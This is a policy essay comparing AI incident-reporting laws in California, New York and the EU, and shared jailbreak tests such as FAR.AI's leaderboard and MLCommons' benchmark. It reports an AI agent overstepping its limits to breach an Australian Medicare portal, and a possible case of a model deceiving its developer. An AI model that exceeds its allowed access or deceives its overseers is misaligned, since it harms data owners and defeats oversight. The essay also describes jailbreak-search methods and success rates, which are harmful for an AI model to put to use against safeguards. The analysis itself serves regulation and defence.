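California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws for the most powerful models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York rewrote its law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 to match California's more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

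Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives exact deadlines, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must still report serious incidents, but can show their compliance in another way.

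| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
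| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the same in an emergency | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information under the AI Act |
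| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
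- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or another serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

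That last condition excludes much misuse, because a person who uses a model to commit a crime usually supervises the model. In the 2025 spying campaign run through Claude, people reviewed the model's work and approved its next steps. A developer could argue that such a campaign falls outside the definition even if it does billions of dollars in damage.

The state laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Every developer of a covered model has to report, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

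New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. New York's deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't delay its report by investigating until it is certain. California's deadline starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument.

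The EU's Code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Developers must report even a suspected link to the model if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. The Code also requires much more detail than the state laws. California's reporting form has to include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The EU's final report has to explain the cause, including how anyone got around the safeguards.

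### Four incidents tested against the laws

Consider four invented incidents involving a model that all the laws cover:

1. **Jailbreak with no known harm.** A tester finds a universal jailbreak for biology, and the developer sees no sign that anyone else has used it.
2. **Foiled attack.** A user jailbreaks the model and starts an attack on a water company, but the developer closes the account before any damage occurs.
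3. **Successful cyberattack.** A user directs the model to break into a group of hospitals and steal patient records. The user approves the main steps, the damage comes to $20 million, and nobody is hurt.
4. **Stolen weights.** An outsider copies the model's weights, but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone.

| Incident | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with no known harm | No report | No report | No incident report |
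| Foiled attack | No report | No report | Probably no incident report |
| Successful cyberattack | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Stolen weights | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |

All four incidents could go unreported in California and New York. Illinois uses the same definition, so its law would produce the same result.

Even if a patient died because the hospitals had lost their computers, the state laws would probably not require the developer to report the attack. The reporting categories that require only one death cover either tampering with or stealing the model's weights, or losing control of the model. An attack in which the model follows its user's orders arguably fits neither. EU rules would require the developer to report the death as well as the breach.

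The treatment of stolen weights is the hardest to defend. A thief could use the model without its safeguards, so the government would want to know about the theft before anyone gets hurt. New York's earlier version went further by counting unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the amendments removed this reporting requirement.

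The EU's Code also largely lets developers decide whether to report jailbreaks and foiled attacks. They must describe failed safeguards and related near misses only when they report a serious incident. The AI Office might learn of a jailbreak sooner if the jailbreak led the developer to update its risk report on the model, because signatories must share such updates within five business days.

### Attempts to widen California's law

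Within seven months of the California law taking effect, the Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow its definition was. State officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain. They thought the model might have used deception, but doubted that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. They also noticed that officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it meets such a test, but the report is supposed to supply those details.

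In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Constantin reports that the company wanted it to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The payoff table suggests a commercial reason for this. OpenAI had already accepted the disadvantages of disclosing, and a legal duty would impose them on its competitors too. The proposal would probably not change the result of any of the four invented incidents, because it concerns what models do before release rather than what users do with them afterwards.

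In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order can't change SB 53's definition of an incident. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November (Ziosi, 2026), still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but the review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not what counts as an incident.

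### Would broader duties discourage voluntary sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum has warned that reporting requirements can discourage voluntary sharing, especially if they are too broad. Officials might also overlook serious jailbreaks if companies had to report every one. Companies would interpret vague definitions differently, so nobody could compare their reports.

These are reasonable concerns about a duty to report everything, but they are a weaker defence of the present state laws, under which a developer could have its weights stolen and tell nobody. Theft of weights is also clear enough that companies would seldom disagree about whether it had happened.

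Arnold and Llerena argue that relying on voluntary disclosure penalises honesty, because companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. They would require companies to report unexpected events, signs that a model has advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, even when no harm resulted. To reduce the burden, a company could send a brief notice at first and a full account after it had dealt with the incident. For less urgent matters, it could send periodic reports with aggregated, anonymised details.

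A badly designed reporting duty can also give companies a reason not to investigate. If a developer has to report only what its own risk assessments uncover, it can avoid reporting problems by testing less. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum standards for the assessments. Similarly, a developer that keeps few records will find few incidents of misuse to report.

### Evidence from data breaches and aviation

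Companies have faced a similar choice about data breaches for decades. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, and to disclose when investors already thought an attack fairly likely.

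Part of the larger fall may have been punishment for the concealment. The study also couldn't include attacks that nobody discovered. Still, it supports the main argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, which is that companies leave out the incidents that matter most. OpenAI made its announcement about Hugging Face only after the victim had made the attack public, although it may have needed those five days to establish what had happened.

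Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that US state laws requiring companies to disclose breaches had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. People told of a breach can change their passwords or watch their bank accounts. When a jailbreak comes to light, other developers are best placed to act. But the California and New York laws provide for passing reports to other parts of government, not to other developers, so a report might do little to stop the same jailbreak elsewhere.

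Aviation suggests that mandatory and voluntary reporting can exist side by side. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots can report lesser mistakes to NASA's confidential system, and the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an accidental violation reported there within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. Even with the mandatory rule in place, pilots send NASA tens of thousands of voluntary reports a year. But pilots have a personal licence to protect, so an AI company would need a different incentive.

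The EU has adopted part of this approach. The European Commission published a reporting template for AI incidents in November 2025 and has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm compares this to European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. A company could still be penalized for what caused the incident.

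### The chance of being found out

Penalties discourage silence only if companies think they might be caught. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies with billions in revenue. With a 20% chance of being caught, it raises the average cost of staying silent by $200,000, far less than the $3 million cost of disclosure in the invented example. New York's higher maximum would add $600,000. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million, or $120 million on average at the same odds. Companies also obey laws for reasons other than money, and the breach study suggests that investors may also punish companies that are caught.

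California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Employees may be the only people who know that a company is hiding an incident, so protecting them makes it more likely that the incident will become known.

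SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

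Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who finds a hidden incident may not qualify if safety is not part of their job. But "illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking.

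If the narrow definition of an incident means that a company doesn't have to report stolen weights, hiding the theft may not break the law. An employee who reveals it then has to rely on showing a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to judge than a missed reporting deadline. The employee would be in a stronger position if the company had also made a false public statement about catastrophic risks, because SB 53 forbids that.

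New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's Code includes, among its examples of a healthy safety culture, a ban on retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes the information they give the authorities is true. The Code's chairs also recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

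### Australia's late notice of the Medicare breach

A disclosure can also come too late to be useful. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent itself overstepped its limits, rather than being misused by a user, but the case is still evidence about delay because a developer has the same reasons to put off an embarrassing notice whether a person or a model caused the breach.

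Australia waited at least nine weeks for notice of the breach, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. That is about four times California's 15-day deadline and more than 12 times the EU's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. But these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI took most of that time to notice the breach, better monitoring by the company would have helped Australia more than a stricter deadline.

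A deadline in one of the three laws might not have helped Australia anyway. The incident rules in California, New York and the EU require developers to report to each jurisdiction's own authorities, but not to the victim or a foreign government. A hospital whose records were stolen with the use of a model could therefore learn of the theft later than an EU official. Requiring developers to notify the victim as well would be a simple improvement, because the victim can often do the most to limit the damage.

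### The Paris Call and proposals in Congress

An international agreement could get such warnings across borders. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They set no deadline for the alerts. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

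The Paris Call may have some effect, because a public promise makes silence somewhat more embarrassing. But the drawbacks of sending an alert are almost the same for a company as before. The Call also sets no deadline, so a signatory that waited three months, as OpenAI may have done with Australia, could still say it had kept its word.

The US Congress has not passed a law creating a general duty to report AI incidents. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not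 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026). The department could give developers one obvious place to send reports, but the bill's main purpose is to stop dangerous systems from being built.

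Under their current laws, California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, provided it is about as strict or stricter. New York would still receive copies of the reports. One federal filing could then replace several state ones without any loss of information. But if Congress copied California's definition and overrode broader state laws, developers across the country could legally keep quiet about all four invented incidents.

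## Should every developer's safeguards face the same tests?

Under reporting laws, officials learn about a weak safeguard only after it has failed. If every developer's safeguards faced the same tests, governments and customers could find the weak ones earlier. Developers now mostly choose their own tests and compare each new model with the one before it. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-6 Astra's refusals with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows that OpenAI improved, but not whether its safeguards are stronger than Google's.

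*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described the same problem. It cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on the most advanced models by March 2024. Nothing ensured that evaluators tested the major models on the same benchmarks.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked the leading models of four developers in the same way (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which an attacker could combine in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

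The researchers tried these attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half are requests for technical information that has little legitimate use, and the other half have an openly stated harmful purpose.

Trying every attack on every goal with four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers worked in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight goals in each area. If an attack worked on at least four of the eight, they tried it on 24 new goals in that area, and if it worked on at least 12 of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%).

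| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's choices worked on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any one model. FAR.AI also tested three older models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, but found many for Grok 4.3.

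FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one area, and most of the universal jailbreaks that random search found worked in only one. In biology, the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI seems to have repaired its biology safeguards between the two versions and left those in the other four areas about as weak as before, or weaker.

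The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, which would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. Random search is therefore a poor way to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a better way may exist.

### How far to trust the results

In August, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that a universal jailbreak had since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's test could easily have missed this jailbreak, because the researchers set every attack in advance. They left out methods that adjust an attack after each refusal, which are often stronger but cost too much to run thousands of times. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describes the test as a minimum that any public model should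 pass.

The grading also missed many successful attacks. Three automated graders judged each answer. When members of FAR.AI's red team checked a sample of 600 by hand, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes.

The 75% threshold for counting a jailbreak as universal magnifies the effect of the graders' misses. If the graders missed the same share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, so only nearly perfect jailbreaks would count as universal. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% and fail. The real errors must have been smaller or less uniform, since ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 passed in biology. But FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, and its low numbers for biology are the least reliable.

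FAR.AI drew the hand-checked sample from earlier models, so it included no answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best. Nobody has therefore measured how often the graders missed jailbreaks of these two models. I would be surprised if missed jailbreaks explained a gap of 63 to zero, but they make the zeros less certain.

The test also does not penalise a developer for blocking too much, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was probably still blocking almost all biology requests, including those from honest biologists, which partly explains the model's clean result in that area.

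FAR.AI tested only hosted models, and only in conversation, so the results don't cover open-weight models or agents that carry out a task over many steps. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

Rohin Shah, who directs work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. A common severity rating for single jailbreaks, like the one Ferreira describes, would help settle that point. But the goals concerned weapons and hacking, and Zhu and colleagues found that the most capable models lose little accuracy on knowledge questions when jailbroken. Google's reply would be stronger if it showed that the 249 jailbreaks produced useless advice. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI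 did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

### What the Minimal Standard requires

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, based on the same attacks. To meet it, a developer needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, such that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or hacking.

A developer can choose how to meet the standard. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering requests and answers separately, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They also recommend testing combinations of jailbreaks, since a model that resists two techniques separately may fail when an attacker combines them. Several developers already use such defences, so a company that fails to meet the standard can't easily argue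 that it is impossible.

FAR.AI says that passing the standard does not certify a model as secure, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, other kinds of harm, and damage that a model does without any malicious user. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, withstood the test and still had a universal jailbreak.

A regulator would need more exact wording. For example, it could set the threshold for "readily discoverable" at one success per 1,000 random attacks. To be 95% sure that the success rate is below that, a tester would have to run about 3,000 random attacks without a success, three times as many as FAR.AI did.

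### Newer models and other rankings

Developers have released several models since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, includes some from November. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
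| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of at least one success within 49 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. This gap between OpenAI and Google looks far narrower than the one FAR.AI found, but the two measures are too different to show that Google has caught up. Succeeding once on a single request is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests.

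The security company F5 agreed with FAR.AI about which models were strongest and weakest in the summer. In August it ranked Fable 5 first for security among the models it had tested and Grok 4.5 last (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). Agreement between separate tests is better evidence than either ranking alone, because a quirk in one set of attacks is unlikely to appear in the other.

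Some rankings also count wrongful refusals. Scale AI publishes two scores for each model, one for harmful answers and one for refusing harmless requests, and ranks models by the first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the two into one index that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. If refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds of the index, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that handled 95% of both kinds of request correctly would score 95. A single number is easier to use, but it can hide why a model did badly, and anyone who disagrees with the weights needs the separate scores.

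Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' services, but it runs open-weight models on its own computers without outside classifiers, as an attacker would. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in a recent independent comparison of how models behave as agents.

### MLCommons' benchmark

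Industry has been working on a shared test of its own. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, released a draft jailbreak test in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, explain that testers first give a system hazardous requests in plain form, then give it requests disguised with known jailbreaks. The main result is the difference:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

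Jailbreak attacks reduced the share of safe answers from 39 text systems by an average of 19.81 percentage points, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades the systems on five levels, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 29 systems dropped one level, six dropped two, and none scored above Good.

A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. If one system falls from 95% safe answers to 75% when requests are disguised, its gap is 20 points. Another that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only five points, but it gives unsafe answers to 45% of the disguised requests, compared with 25% for the first. Buyers should therefore also look at the grade under attack, which MLCommons reports too.

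The draft was of little use to buyers because MLCommons did not name the systems it tested. Goel and colleagues write that the draft covered only open-weight models, so its results can't be compared with FAR.AI's, which cover only hosted models. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, with public rankings and more languages.

The draft is more useful inside a company. Goel and colleagues suggest that, before a release, a company set the largest gap it will accept for each kind of hazard. It would then repeat the test whenever it changes the model or learns of a new kind of attack.

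| Test | What it covers | Are models named? | Does it count wrongful refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, for FAR.AI | Seven hosted models from four developers | Yes | No |
| MLCommons draft | 39 text systems | No | No |
| Gray Swan, chemical and biological tests | 54 models | Yes | No |
| Artificial Analysis | 56 models, both hosted and open-weight | Yes | Yes |

### Common principles instead of common attacks

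Britain's AISI instead proposed a series of steps for developers to follow, in its February 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are good enough, and plans how to keep checking them after release. It then explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

AISI's principles can cover safeguards that a set of jailbreak prompts can't test, such as account bans and the speed of repairs. A company that caught and banned an attacker after the tenth attempt would get no credit for it on FAR.AI's test. But two developers could both follow AISI's principles and aim for very different levels of protection. A developer that planned only for unskilled attackers could make a coherent case for weak safeguards.

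Common tests and developers' own arguments for their safeguards work better together. The test result would be one piece of evidence in a developer's argument, and the developer would find a poor result hard to dismiss if every rival had done better.

### Attackers can choose the weakest model

The main reason for common tests is that an attacker needs to jailbreak only one model. Suppose four equally capable models cost $14,000, $14,000, $278 and $58 to jailbreak. An attacker who knows these costs would pay $58. If the developers of the two strongest models doubled the cost of jailbreaking them, the attacker would still pay $58. If a shared standard instead raised the cost for the two weakest models to $1,000 each, the cheapest attack would cost about 17 times as much.

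One reply is that attackers would switch to open-weight models, which standards for hosted models cannot cover. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which NIST published, supports this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attempts to write exploits or attack networks. An attacker would therefore not have needed a jailbreak.

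But Kimi K3 was also much worse at hacking than the leading American models. A standard for hosted models protects against misuse of abilities that open models don't yet have, for the four to seven months until open models catch up. That is a reason to test the most capable models first and to worry less about an easy jailbreak of a weak one.

A standard also cannot compare the two kinds of model on price alone. Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200 by Vonk's account, while a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58. These prices make GLM-5.3 look better protected, but a fair comparison would also record whether the developer can still repair a failure.

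### Customers have little to compare

Common tests would also help customers, who now have to choose between companies that describe their safeguards in different terms. A school that wants a chatbot, for example, can quickly compare prices but not safeguards.

Published rankings of safeguards can embarrass a developer, but customers may not care enough for them to change much. If a criminal uses Grok to attack a hospital, a bank that uses Grok for its letters loses nothing, and the rankings don't make it pay for the harm. The bank will reasonably care more about price and quality.

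Governments have more reason to care because they have to deal with the attacks. FAR.AI suggests making its standard a condition of government contracts. A developer that wanted those contracts would have to fix its weakest areas, which would benefit every other user of the same model.

### Objections to a common test, and replies

A developer could train its safeguards to block the published attacks and leave them weak against everything else. Selecting attacks at random helps, because a model that resists thousands of unpredictable combinations has defenses that work beyond the published examples. Testers can also keep some attacks secret. If a new version blocks every old attack but lets through 5% of new ones, the developer has mostly trained it to pass the test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. MLCommons has a hidden set for its ordinary safety benchmark, but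 it took the questions for its draft jailbreak test from the practice set that developers can see.

A common test would mean sharing the same working jailbreaks with many testers, developers and officials, any of whom could leak them. FAR.AI removed the details from its public report and offers the full version on request to governments, AI developers and established security researchers. It also sent the full version to frontier companies before publication so that they could improve their defences. This makes a leak less useful to attackers, but it also gives those companies a chance to tune their safeguards to the particular attacks in the test. A standard therefore needs to include attacks that no developer has seen, as well as older ones that every developer can defend against.

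Jailbreaks change quickly, so a list of test attacks written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Lawmakers could instead write the goal into the law and let another body choose and update the attacks. FAR.AI plans regular revisions, and Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. In its November contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If testers keep a few old attacks in every edition, they can compare this year's models with last year's.

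Large companies can pay for a long series of tests, but a start-up may not be able to. A basic test seems affordable. Finding 18 jailbreaks of Gemini at $278 each suggests that a search costs roughly $5,000, though FAR.AI also had to write the goals and pay experts to review them. Those extra costs arise only once, and many developers can share them. Building good classifiers is the greater burden. Size alone is still a poor reason for an exemption, because a very capable model is as useful to an attacker whether its developer is small or large. A rule could instead exempt models that are too weak to help with serious harm.

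### Companies testing one another

Developers know their own systems best and can test them before release, but they have an interest in good results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the findings. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted its jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini did. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did.

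Each company had relaxed some outer safeguards for the other's testers. The results are therefore better evidence about the models than about the protected services the public used. Each company also used its own tests, so nobody could combine the results into a ranking.

A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, and both companies published findings unfavorable to themselves. But two companies that depend on each other's goodwill may agree to test each other less strictly. Exchanges like this one also leave out any developer that declines to take part, and that developer may well have the weakest safeguards.

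### Private testers

Independent organisations can test the safeguards of any developer whose models are on public sale, even if the developer objects. FAR.AI, for example, did not need SpaceXAI's agreement to test Grok. Such organisations can also move quickly and publish developers' names.

Many of the groups that design or run safeguards tests depend on the industry. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, and Gray Swan worked on the safeguards tests for Fable 5.1. The MLCommons paper has co-authors from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Qualcomm. None of this shows that their results are biased, and Google's employees helped to write a test that could embarrass Google. But if a developer picks and pays its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one. Paying auditors from a common fund and having a public body assign them would remove much of that temptation.

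### Government institutes

AISI and CAISI don't need developers' fees, and they can work together across borders, as they did on Kimi K3. They also have experts who can spend hours adapting an attack to one system, as Davies and his team do at AISI. These tailored attacks find faults a fixed test would miss, but they are harder to repeat identically for every company.

The institutes' main weakness is a lack of power. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that testing before release has limited value if the institutes can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no duty to listen to them. Companies can also decide how much access to give the institutes. Legal powers would help, but they would make an institute's political independence more important. CAISI belongs to the same department that ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, so a developer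 might suspect CAISI of having other motives for reporting a bad result.

Dividing the work between an institute and private testers would suit the strengths of each. The institute could set the standard, hold the secret attacks used in testing, and focus its own experts on the most capable models, while private testers could run the routine tests.

### Audit laws

California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety reports, but the companies are still describing their own work. An Illinois law goes further and will require outside auditors to evaluate developers' safety practices.

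An auditor who checks a company's practices may confirm that it followed its own safety plan without testing whether $58 is enough to break its model. If the plan sets a low standard, the company could pass the audit and still have the weakest safeguards on the market. The public would learn more from these audits if auditors had to run a common set of attacks and publish the results, along with the share of harmless requests that the same safeguards refused.
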